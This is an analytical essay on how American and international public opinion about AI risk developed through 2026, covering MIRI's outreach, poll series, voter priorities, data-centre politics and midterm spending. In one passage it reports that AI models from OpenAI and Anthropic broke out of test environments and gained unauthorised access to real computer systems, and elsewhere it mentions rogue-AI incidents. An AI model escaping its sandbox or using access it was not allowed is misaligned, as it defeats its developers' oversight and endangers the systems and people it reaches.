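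The same newsletter promoted *The AI Doc*, a documentary in which two MIRI staff appear. The film sold about 80,000 tickets in its first ten days, more than an average documentary sells in its run. Even if every buyer was American, that is about 0.03 percent of US adults. MIRI acknowledged that the film hadn't reached a critical mass.

The largest burst of attention came in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic with a warning similar to MIRI's. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asked why this warning had spread when so many earlier ones hadn't. That autumn MIRI announced that "the global conversation on AI has begun". It credited Coxon's resignation, calls for a slowdown from AI executives and employees, and a series of incidents involving rogue AI systems, but didn't list its own book.

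### Too early, badly done or too quiet?

The best evidence that the early outreach was premature is how differently people reacted to much the same message in 2023. Yudkowsky was still delivering it, more bluntly than before, but now his readers had used ChatGPT. Several famous AI researchers also began to issue warnings that year, so ChatGPT may not explain all of the difference. Still, MIRI couldn't have brought about either change in 2006.

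The case that MIRI did its outreach badly rests mostly on impressions, some of which were unreliable. When Bourgon announced the new strategy, one supporter complained that the *TIME* article hadn't sounded professional enough. Another, from a group that had measured the article's effect on readers, reported that the numbers were "actually pretty good". Jonah's mathematicians may have been as unrepresentative of the public as the first supporter. But his more general point, that people judge a warning by who gives it, looks more plausible after Coxon, who had worked for one of the companies he was warning about and whose warning drew more attention than MIRI's had. A proper test would give the same argument to similar audiences under different names, and MIRI could have run one cheaply at any time since 2006.

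It is harder to say what was lost in the years when MIRI did little public outreach. By MIRI's own account, the research it chose instead didn't solve the problem, but nobody could have known that in 2013. MIRI also helped create a field whose members later warned the public. If Muehlhauser's estimate was roughly right, a mass campaign in those years would have attracted very few active supporters.

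The clearest loss came in 2023, when journalists wanted to talk to MIRI and it had hardly anyone to send. Its book appeared almost three years after ChatGPT. Drexler had wanted sound proposals to be circulating before the public became alarmed. MIRI could have tested its explanations and trained its spokespeople during the quiet years, even if the public wasn't listening yet. It did most of that work in 2024, after some of the journalists had moved on.

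## What does the public now think about AI?

By the autumn of 2026 most Americans had used AI, about six in ten voters said it could get out of control and endanger humanity, and most adults thought it was developing too fast. Fewer than half of voters called AI very important to their vote. So the awakening seems to have largely happened in people's awareness and beliefs, but not in their priorities.

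In June 2018, YouGov surveyed 2,000 American adults for the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe. Forty-one percent supported developing AI and 22 percent opposed it, while 82 percent said that AI and robots needed careful management. The median respondent saw a 54 percent chance that by 2028 machines would be able to do almost every economically relevant task better than the typical human. Twelve percent thought the result of such machines would be extremely bad, possibly human extinction.

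More than four years before ChatGPT, ordinary Americans were already giving forecasts about as bold as Vinge's. But people will give a pollster a date even for something they hadn't thought about before hearing the question, so these answers show little more than that the idea didn't strike them as absurd.

### Almost everyone has heard

In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), a survey of US adults conducted with Bentley University, 70 percent called themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI, up from 64 percent in 2024. In a Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 US adults in mid-March 2026, only 27 percent said they had never used AI, according to HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds*. More than half had used it for research, up from 37 percent a year earlier. Tynes reports in *Pew* that about half of US adults now use chatbots,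 up from a third two years earlier, and nearly a quarter use them every day.

Nanotechnology never got this far, since about half of the Americans in Kahan's 2006 survey had heard nothing about it.

People who use chatbots may never have heard that machines could soon outthink everyone. Gallup asked how AI compares with people at several tasks, including driving a car and giving medical or financial advice. Americans still thought AI did worse at every task Gallup asked about in both 2023 and 2026, although more of them now thought it did about as well. Opinion shifted most on driving a car, where the share who thought AI did worse than a person fell by seven percentage points. Helping students with homework was the only task where the share who thought AI did better than a person rose, and it rose only from 26 to 29 percent.

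Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 US adults online from 17 to 20 September 2026, shortly after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, in The Straits Times, reports that 69 percent said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight. People tend to overstate how closely they follow the news, but even half that share of US adults would be a far larger audience than any early singularity group had.

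### Five years of the same question

Since 2021 the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Its *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 52 percent were more concerned, 9 percent were more excited and 37 percent felt both equally, in a survey of 3,488 US adults conducted from 22 to 28 June 2026. Gallup has a shorter series on whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both.

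| Question and group | Earliest figure | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew: more concerned than excited, all adults | 37% (2021) | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Pew: more concerned than excited, under 30 | 31% (2021) | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| Gallup: more harm than good, all adults | 40% (2023) | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Gallup: more harm than good, under 30 | 30% (2023) | 27% | 36% | 47% |

Beril (2026), in *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI*, supplies Pew's 2024 figure for the under-30s, and Tynes the one for 2025.

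Concern about AI in Pew's series had risen to 52 percent by 2023 and has hardly moved since, so comparing only the first and last figures would wrongly suggest that it is still climbing. Nearly all of the rise among people over 30 came in the first two years. Gallup's overall figure fell after 2023 and then climbed back almost to where it started. Quinnipiac recorded a steeper change, with the share saying AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives rising from 44 percent in April 2025 to 55 percent in March 2026.

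The warnings of September 2026 brought the danger of AI more coverage than it had ever had. Quinnipiac repeated its question in the last week of that month, and the result was 53 percent. Reuters and Ipsos found that the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36 percent in August to 39 percent in September. With samples of about 1,300 people, a three-point change could easily be chance.

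Answers to their question about catastrophe changed even less. In a poll of registered voters that ended on 5 October, 62 percent said AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* notes that the share was roughly the same in August 2025. In a similar Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023, about six in ten Americans viewed AI as a threat to humanity, according to The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023). Evidently, most of the people who would come to hold this view already held it within six months of ChatGPT's release.

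### From 73 percent to almost nobody

The share of Americans who believe that AI may end humanity depends on what a pollster means by "believe". These are the answers from five polls in the second half of 2026.

| Poll | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 1,202 adults, 24–27 September | They are very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
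| Reuters/Ipsos, registered voters, to 5 October | AI could get out of control and risk the future of humankind | 62% |
| Public First for Politico, 2,064 adults, 13–15 September | There is at least a significant risk that AI destroys humanity | 37% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, adults, October | There is a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI | 33% |
| Pew, 2,779 registered voters, 6–12 July | AI is what they most want candidates to talk about | Not among the listed answers |

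The first figure comes from Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). People can easily say they are "concerned" about a risk, or that it "could" happen, even if they think it unlikely. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 2 percent can sensibly be very concerned, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down. Only 38 percent said they were very concerned, which is close to the shares in the two polls that asked people how large they thought the risk was. About a third of Americans seem to think the danger is substantial, and about another third are uneasy about it.

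The Politico poll also offered a stronger answer, that AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, and 17 percent chose it (The Blaze, *Poll*, 2026). Another 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one. Taken literally, the 17 percent would mean that about 45 million American adults expect AI to wipe out humanity. Some of them must believe this, but others probably chose the strongest answer to show how alarmed they were, and online polls also collect some careless answers.

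Pew's question is the hardest test because respondents have to think of AI unprompted. In Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026), 29 percent of voters named an economic issue, 9 percent government ethics and reform, 7 percent immigration and 5 percent healthcare. The least common answers listed were foreign policy and Trump, at 4 percent each. The question was about election candidates rather than threats to humanity, and Pew asked it two months before Coxon resigned, so an open question in October might have found more people thinking about AI. But a public that expected extinction would surely have wanted candidates to mention it.

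Changes in question wording can also create the appearance of a trend. In May 2023 Quinnipiac asked 1,819 adults whether AI would threaten humanity or help it, and 54 percent said threaten. The 73 percent from 2026 can't be read as a 19-point rise, because the 2023 question made people weigh the danger against the benefits, while the 2026 question let people who expected both say they were concerned.

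A missing middle option matters just as much for milder questions. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52 percent did, while 39 percent said "more harm". ABC, The Washington Post and Ipsos reported only good and bad answers about AI's effect on society, and 57 percent said bad. Many of the people who account for the difference would presumably have chosen "equal" in Gallup's poll.

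### Jobs first, extinction last

Fewer Americans see a high risk of human extinction from AI than of other harms. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, The Pulse of NH's report on the ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos results, gives the share who saw a "high risk" of each outcome: 73 percent for AI hacking secure computer systems, 65 percent for the loss of many jobs, 62 percent for people losing the ability to make their own decisions, 54 percent for greater inequality and 33 percent for human extinction. The ranking reflects how likely people think each outcome is, and one in three is a surprisingly large share to see a high risk of everyone dying, so extinction's last place is not as dismissive as it may seem.

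More people also fear human misuse of AI than fear autonomous AI. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 52 percent were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent were more worried about autonomous AI agents. This fits what Hibbard always thought, that the owners were the main problem.

Worry about jobs is more common and still growing. Gallup found that 79 percent of adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Pew found that 71 percent expected this over the next twenty years, up from 64 percent in 2024. In the October Reuters/Ipsos poll, 84 percent of voters called AI a threat to American workers, compared with 74 percent for foreign competition, 73 percent for large corporations and 60 percent for illegal immigration.

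Far fewer people expect to lose their own job. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27 percent of workers worried in 2026 that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points in a year. Most people seem to think that AI will take other people's jobs. The same gap appears in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), where 40 percent of Americans called generative AI very or extremely risky for society but only 23 percent said the same about the risk to themselves. In the ABC poll, too, Americans thought AI was bad for society by 57 to 42 percent but split almost evenly, 50 to 49, on whether it was good for them personally.

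Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* that nearly two-thirds of respondents to Quinnipiac's March poll expected AI to make education worse, while 27 percent expected it to improve schools. In 2024, 66 percent of US adults told Pew they were extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, compared with 56 percent who were as concerned about job losses.

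These opinions are compatible with any view of how powerful AI will become. A parent can think chatbots are ruining homework without believing that a machine will ever be smarter than she is. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, asked Americans whether anyone would build superhuman AI. A majority expected that someone would, though more people thought a technical barrier or the government would prevent superhuman AI than thought the same of AI that matches human experts.

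### The people who build it

In 2024, Pew asked 5,410 US adults and 1,013 American AI experts many of the same questions. It found the experts through lists of authors and presenters at AI conferences. The experts were much more optimistic. Fifty-six percent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17 percent of the public. Fifteen percent of experts were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 51 percent of the public, and 39 percent expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, compared with 64 percent of the public.

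The public and experts agreed on two points. Slightly more than half of each group worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI. Both groups also worried about inaccurate information, experts if anything more than the public.

AI researchers don't dismiss the risk of extinction either. A later round of the survey that Katja Grace led, conducted in late 2023, covered 2,778 of them. The median researcher put the chance that advanced AI leads to human extinction or something similarly bad at about 5 percent. Between 38 and 51 percent, depending on how the question was worded, gave such outcomes at least a 10 percent chance.

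The public's answers are hard to compare with the experts' because pollsters asked the public to choose words and asked the researchers for numbers. A researcher who answers "10 percent" and a member of the public who answers "high risk" might have the same risk of extinction in mind, so the surveys don't show that a third of the public is more frightened than the experts. Both expert surveys also predate the AI systems of 2025 and 2026, and experts may have changed their minds more than the public has.

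The public may even have expected advanced AI sooner than researchers did. In 2023, the researchers' combined forecast gave an even chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. Zhang and Dafoe's respondents had given a date nearly twenty years earlier for a somewhat weaker achievement. I wouldn't credit the public with foresight, since most of them had never considered the question.

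### China, India and Europe

Americans are among the most concerned about AI of the 25 countries Pew surveyed in spring 2025. Half of adults in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 34 percent in the median country and 16 percent in South Korea. Pew also found that 89 percent of adults in India trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 44 percent in the United States.

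That survey left out China, but a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries included it. The poll appears in the 2025 edition of the Stanford AI Index, a yearly collection of data on the field. In China, 83 percent agreed that products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States and 36 percent in the Netherlands. Since 2022, agreement had risen by 10 points in both Germany and France and by 4 points in the United States.

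Part of the difference between China and the West may come from who answers. Ipsos polls online, and its samples in China and India have a larger share of city-dwellers and graduates than the population does. Chinese respondents may also hesitate to criticise a technology that their government promotes. Neither problem is likely to explain a gap of 44 points. But the question is about products and services, not superhuman AI, and Chinese people who like the AI products they use might worry about extinction as much as Americans do.

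### The young have soured fastest

In 1997 Yudkowsky suggested that people who grew up with computers would find intelligent machines less alien. For a while, polls seemed to support this. Young adults were the least worried group in Pew's 2021 survey, and in 2023 a Quinnipiac analyst said all but the youngest Americans expected AI to be a "vehicle of destruction".

Three years later, the youngest adults were at least as negative as everyone else. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 65 percent of people under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 59 percent of people in their thirties and 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. In an AP-NORC poll from 24 to 28 September, 70 percent of people under 30 said AI was developing too fast, compared with 60 percent of those aged 60 and over (Pointer, 2026, *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast*). That gap isn't large,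 and views didn't closely follow age in a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Many of the people who were under 30 in both 2021 and 2026 must have become more concerned about AI, because new members alone are unlikely to explain the rise in concern from 31 to 55 percent in Pew's youngest group. People aged 23 to 29 in 2026 were roughly 18 to 24 in 2021, so they belonged to the group both times, and they make up about seven-twelfths of it today. If 31 percent of them were still concerned, as in 2021, then 89 percent of 18- to 22-year-olds would have to be concerned to bring the average up to 55.

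Tynes notes that younger adults use chatbots more than older adults do, so avoidance of AI doesn't explain the result. The result counts against the idea that familiarity with a technology makes people comfortable with it. Kahan had found the same weakness in that idea with nanotechnology.

### Eleventh out of sixteen

In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44 percent of registered voters called AI very important to their vote in the November 2026 midterm elections, which put it eleventh of 16 issues. The economy came first with 84 percent, followed by the future of democracy with 73. AI was just behind abortion and gun policy, and just ahead of the environment and climate (41 percent). Pew surveyed 3,917 registered voters from 28 September to 4 October, according to its *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026),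 so the September warnings were still recent.

Forty-four percent is a lot for a subject that hardly figured in elections a few years earlier. But voters could call as many of the sixteen issues very important as they liked, and a majority did so for eight of them. Pollsters who made people be more selective got lower numbers. The AP Voter Poll asked roughly 100,000 midterm voters how much AI mattered to their vote. Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026) reports that about a quarter called it a "crucial" factor, although about six in ten thought AI would do more to hurt society. When the same poll asked for the single most important issue facing the country, about four in ten voters said the economy and about three in ten said the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That leaves about three in ten for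 all other issues, including AI, immigration, healthcare and crime.

More voters thought AI threatened American workers than thought illegal immigration did, by 84 to 60 percent. But immigration was a higher priority, with 59 percent calling it very important to their vote, compared with 44 percent for AI. People have had decades to form habits of voting on immigration, and they know where each party stands.

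Of voters who backed Democratic candidates, 54 percent called AI very important, compared with 34 percent of those who backed Republicans. The parties differed less on whether AI would destroy humanity. In the Politico poll, 17 percent on each side thought it almost certainly would, though in the ABC poll, 40 percent of Democrats and 24 percent of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

### Slower, please

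Americans agree much more about what to do about AI than about how much it matters. In the AP-NORC poll covered by the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. Quinnipiac found that 86 percent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, while 9 percent opposed this.

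Support shrinks as the proposal gets more drastic. Quinnipiac offered four options in September. Slowing down was the choice of 47 percent, while 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS also reported a preference for slowing AI down over stopping it. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favoured a pause to reduce the risks, 31 percent wanted development to continue and 22 percent didn't know. MIRI's proposed halt therefore has the support of a large minority, and perhaps a majority of people with an opinion, but a much gentler policy would be more popular.

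Undecided people account for some of the disagreement between polls. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 percent said slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13 percent said it would be bad, so about a third took no side. People who took a side favored slowing down by about four to one.

Campaign groups have published even stronger results. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe, and nearly three-quarters wanted slow, heavily regulated development. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, reported in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), US voters preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative they were offered.

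Sponsors can shape a poll's findings without inventing numbers, because they choose the questions, the alternatives and the results they publish. The best check is whether a pollster with nothing to gain gets a similar answer. Quinnipiac did on safety standards, so the AI Policy Institute's main finding looks sound. Support for a pause is less certain, since the phrase "until it is proven safe" already includes the best argument for pausing, and support was about 15 points lower in Politico's version of the question.

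An AI company could produce equally accurate but much more favorable figures by asking people whether AI is good for them personally, because half would say yes. The public might be less receptive to the argument that regulation would let China win. When Reuters and Ipsos asked whether it was more important for the United States to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world, 73 percent chose safety and 23 percent chose staying ahead.

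This kind of sponsored poll can't show that people care about an issue. It counts a voter who first thought about safety standards when she read the question the same as one who has written to her senator. In AP-NORC's own polling, eight in ten adults said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, but only about four in ten registered voters said new AI laws should be a high priority for the next Congress, according to National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*. About eight in ten said the same of lowering the cost of living.

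### What people would do about it

Opinion polls are poor at measuring action, since they mostly record what people would like others to do. In these surveys, the issue closest to a personal stake is the construction of data centres nearby. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 65 percent opposed building one in their community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. Pew asked voters about political leaders who support building data centres in their area, and 43 percent disliked such leaders "a lot", 18 percent disliked them a little, and 8 percent liked them. This opposition could slow AI down, but a resident who objects to the noise might be happy for the company to build in the next county.

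Few people are boycotting AI. Many adults use it, and use has risen along with distrust. Nearly three-quarters of adults told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

Some people may feel nothing they do would help. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried about self-driving trucks taking his job, and brought up the film *Terminator*. Then he said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it, you know."

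Someone who wants to vote based on AI policy has no obvious party to choose. When Pew asked in July which party people agreed with on AI policy, 23 percent said the Republicans, 22 percent the Democrats and 51 percent neither. No more than 33 percent said neither on any of the other eleven subjects in the survey.

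## What has changed public opinion on AI, and has it changed politics?

Americans became much more worried about AI in the first half of 2023, and nothing since has moved the national average as far. Politics changed mostly in 2026. Officials and legislators reacted to what new AI systems could do, while voters reacted mostly to data centres, the huge computer halls that AI companies were building near their homes.

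### ChatGPT and the letters of 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. When Pew asked about AI in mid-December, 38 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited, almost the same as a year earlier. By early August 2023 the figure had reached 52 percent, and Pew Research Center (2026) found the same percentage in June 2026. So the release had little effect on this figure in its first two weeks, and whatever caused the jump happened mostly in the seven months after that.

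In those months, chatbots spread through offices and schools, and OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI labs to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies signed it. Pew didn't poll often enough to separate the effects of these events.

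Polls about extinction are a little more informative. On 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were that AI would end the human race, and 46 percent were very or somewhat concerned. Respondents had just answered questions about the letter, which might have prompted the concern, so YouGov ran a new poll that left those questions out and let people answer that AI couldn't end humanity. Ten percent chose that answer, and 46 percent were again concerned. The earlier questions therefore don't explain the result. The letter itself still might, because respondents could have read about it in the news and YouGov had no figure from before the letter for comparison.

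If the letters did frighten people, the fear faded. When YouGov (2023) repeated the question in November, 43 percent were concerned. MarketingProfs reports that the figure had fallen to 36 percent in a survey that ended on 3 December 2024. Pew's broader measure of concern stayed just above 50 percent over the same period. Perhaps everyday contact with AI kept people uneasy, while the fear of extinction lasted only as long as experts kept repeating their warnings. Or people may have got used to chatbots and decided that such clumsy systems were unlikely to cause human extinction.

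The fear later returned, mainly among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42 to 61 percent among liberals between 2023 and 2026, while it went from 45 to 44 percent among conservatives. Both groups had seen the same chatbots and could read the same warnings, so neither the chatbots nor the warnings fully explain the difference. By 2026 President Trump favoured fast AI development, and some of the industry's richest investors were funding Republican campaigns, which gave liberals another reason to distrust AI. In Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, people with different values had been similarly divided after reading the same two paragraphs.

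Polls hardly moved after the next big public warning. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it was safe and strong public support for it. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from the same month, in which 53 percent thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Without an earlier answer to the same question, that figure can't show whether the statement had an effect. Answers to the Reuters/Ipsos question about AI getting out of control can be compared over time, and they hardly changed between August 2025 and October 2026.

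### Jobs and electricity bills

Fear for jobs is a better explanation for the change among young adults. Gallup (2026) found that in one year the share of 18- to 29-year-olds who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent, while the share who expected it to create jobs fell from 14 to 5 percent. Opinion of AI in general also worsened fastest in this age group. The two trends may have a common cause, but people starting their careers probably judge AI partly by what they expect it to do to jobs.

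Fear of losing work is a poor explanation for everyone else's views before 2026. YouGov asked American workers four times, starting in July 2023, whether they were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours to AI. Each time, 34 or 35 percent said yes. In the few months before the last of those surveys, the share of Americans who didn't trust AI to give accurate information rose from 43 to 50 percent. So people were losing trust in AI without becoming more afraid for their own work.

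Reported harms and lawsuits are harder to link to any shift in opinion. Parents have been suing chatbot companies over teenagers' suicides since 2024, but Pew's figure for all adults barely changed between 2024 and 2026. Lawsuits over AI systems that escape their makers' control first appear in the headlines of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* on 24 November 2026, too late to have affected most of the polls.

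Data centres gave people something visible to object to. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a poll in which 29 percent said higher electricity costs were their biggest concern, 24 percent said blackouts and 21 percent said job losses. The list of answers probably affected this order, since two of these three were about electricity. Only 12 percent would support a data centre that added $50 to monthly energy prices. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an Associated Press poll in which about two-thirds of Democrats were highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment in September 2026, up from about half in 2025.

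### The hacks and the resignation

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had done research at both companies, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that AI's own developers sincerely thought it might kill everyone by the end of the decade.

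Other researchers had left with similar warnings but attracted far less attention. Jan Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in May 2024 got 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 got roughly 1 million (Fortune, 2026). Coxon's post got more than 170 million, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*.

Lambert (2026) argued in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that earlier warnings hadn't caught on because the public wasn't yet receptive, and that the Hugging Face incident and AI's mathematical breakthroughs had since changed that. The timing is consistent with this explanation, because only seven months separated Sharma's post from Coxon's. But three posts are a small sample, and what spreads online depends a lot on luck. The messages also differed. Leike complained that his company neglected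 safety, while Coxon gave a deadline for everyone's death and attributed that deadline to the people doing the work.

Coxon's post may also have spread further because powerful people joined in. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging a slower pace, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes these calls as adding to a surge of public attention that Coxon had started. Few polls could distinguish an effect of Coxon's post from an effect of Amodei's essay.

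There was little effect on opinion to divide between them. The Reuters/Ipsos and Quinnipiac series barely changed that September. YouGov saw more change, and headlined its report on a poll from 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But the parties were far apart in that poll, with 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans calling the risks very serious. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. Coxon probably made people pay attention to a danger that most of them already told pollsters they believed in.

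### What happens when people read about AI

Experiments can separate the effects of different kinds of AI news that reach people together. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that warnings of extinction make people forget discrimination, misinformation and other harms AI already causes. In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, some people read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, some about its immediate effects on society, and some about its benefits.

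The headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe, and no less concerned about present harms. Whatever they had read, participants worried much more about the present harms. Hoes concluded, in a University of Zurich release, that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically take attention away from present problems. Campaigners don't seem to be competing for a fixed amount of worry. Legislative time is more limited, though, and the study didn't test whether they compete for that. It also measured concern soon after participants read a few headlines, so it can't show whether the effect lasts longer than YouGov's numbers did after 2023.

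In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked what makes people act. They argued that years of messages about extinction had failed to produce a lasting movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and can't picture themselves in the story. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found support for leading with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. The team came from organisations that run or advise campaigns, so they knew what campaigns need but also had a strategy to recommend. Their result is compatible with the one from Zurich, because a headline can make people more afraid of extinction without giving them anything to do about it.

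Learning how AI works may have a different effect from reading about its dangers. In a 2025 paper in the *Journal of Marketing*, Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel compared people's AI literacy, meaning their knowledge of how AI works, with their willingness to use it. In data from many countries and six further studies, people who knew less were usually more willing to use AI, though most people surveyed expected the opposite. Beliefs about AI's abilities, ethics or danger to humanity didn't explain the link. People who knew little were more likely to find AI magical, and felt awe when it did something that had seemed uniquely human.

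This counts against the expectation, held by some nanotechnology researchers, that education would make the public enthusiastic. It doesn't help the campaigners much either, because someone who learns that a chatbot predicts the next word may stop finding it magical and may also stop believing that anything built that way could take over the world.

### The industry's money

AI's backers prepared for the 2026 midterm elections well before the public was paying attention. In August 2025, investors and technology executives launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a group that may spend unlimited sums on elections), with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. Public First, a rival network with money from Anthropic, supported candidates who wanted stricter rules.

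Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, his state's AI safety law, and was running for Congress. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him and Public First spent $15 million to support him. He lost the Democratic primary in June. In Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026), Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, said that Bores had been polling in single digits before the attacks and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of a seat.

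That may be right, but $15 million of friendly advertising could also raise support for an unknown candidate. The race wasn't a clear test of voters' views on AI, because his rival Micah Lasher had co-sponsored the same law and wanted a moratorium on new data centres.

The two networks' spending was much less visible in the autumn. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) cites an analysis by The Intercept. It found that they had put $50.7 million into the primaries and only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general elections. The Intercept's reporter thought they had pulled back once they saw how voters felt about data centres and AI. If so, public opinion had an effect even before the general election, by making the industry's support an embarrassment.

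### What voters decided in November

The winning candidates in New Jersey, Virginia and Georgia had already campaigned on power bills in November 2025, according to Sen's *AI's Power Grab Has to Face Affordability Politics* (2025). In July 2026, people across the country protested against data centres. By the general election, campaigns and outside groups had spent $173 million on advertisements about data centres, almost all of them negative, according to International Business Times' *AI Industry Faces Reckoning as Democrats Win Congress*. That is more than Leading the Future and Public First together spent on the whole midterm campaign.

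Residents of ten states voted directly on data centres. In 44 of the 45 contests with complete counts, they backed new restrictions or rejected new projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*. That was a bad result for the industry, but the number makes the movement look more widespread than it was. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) points out that 21 of the measures that passed were in Ohio, and that some were bans while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Cato opposes most regulation of technology, but the point is fair.

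AI's part in the elections to Congress is much less clear. Democrats won control, and The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (2026) credits promises to restrict data centres with helping them win the governors' races in Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But voters were also angry about many other things. In Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026), 74 percent of adults were very concerned about petrol and energy prices and 73 percent about the price of food and consumer goods, compared with 50 percent about AI's role in the economy. In *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026), voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran.

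In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, while only about a quarter in the AP Voter Poll called AI crucial. The NBC figure is higher partly because it combines "crucial" and "major" answers, and because voters who cared only about a local data centre could say yes. More voters in the NBC poll cited corruption, the cost of living, the war and immigration enforcement than AI and data centres.

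The campaign groups' results don't settle the question either. Forty-one of Leading the Future's 48 candidates won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but Leading the Future had backed many people in safe seats. It also spent more than $4 million on Darline Graham, a Republican senator who lost in South Carolina, a state Trump had carried by 18 points two years earlier. A third group, Tomorrow Together, supported regulation of both AI and data centres and won all six of its races. But Democrats were winning almost everywhere that year, so a group that picked its races well could have done that without influencing any votes.

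### What officials did without being asked

Much of what governments did about advanced AI in 2026 happened before Coxon's post and before the election.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Anthropic announces Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities |
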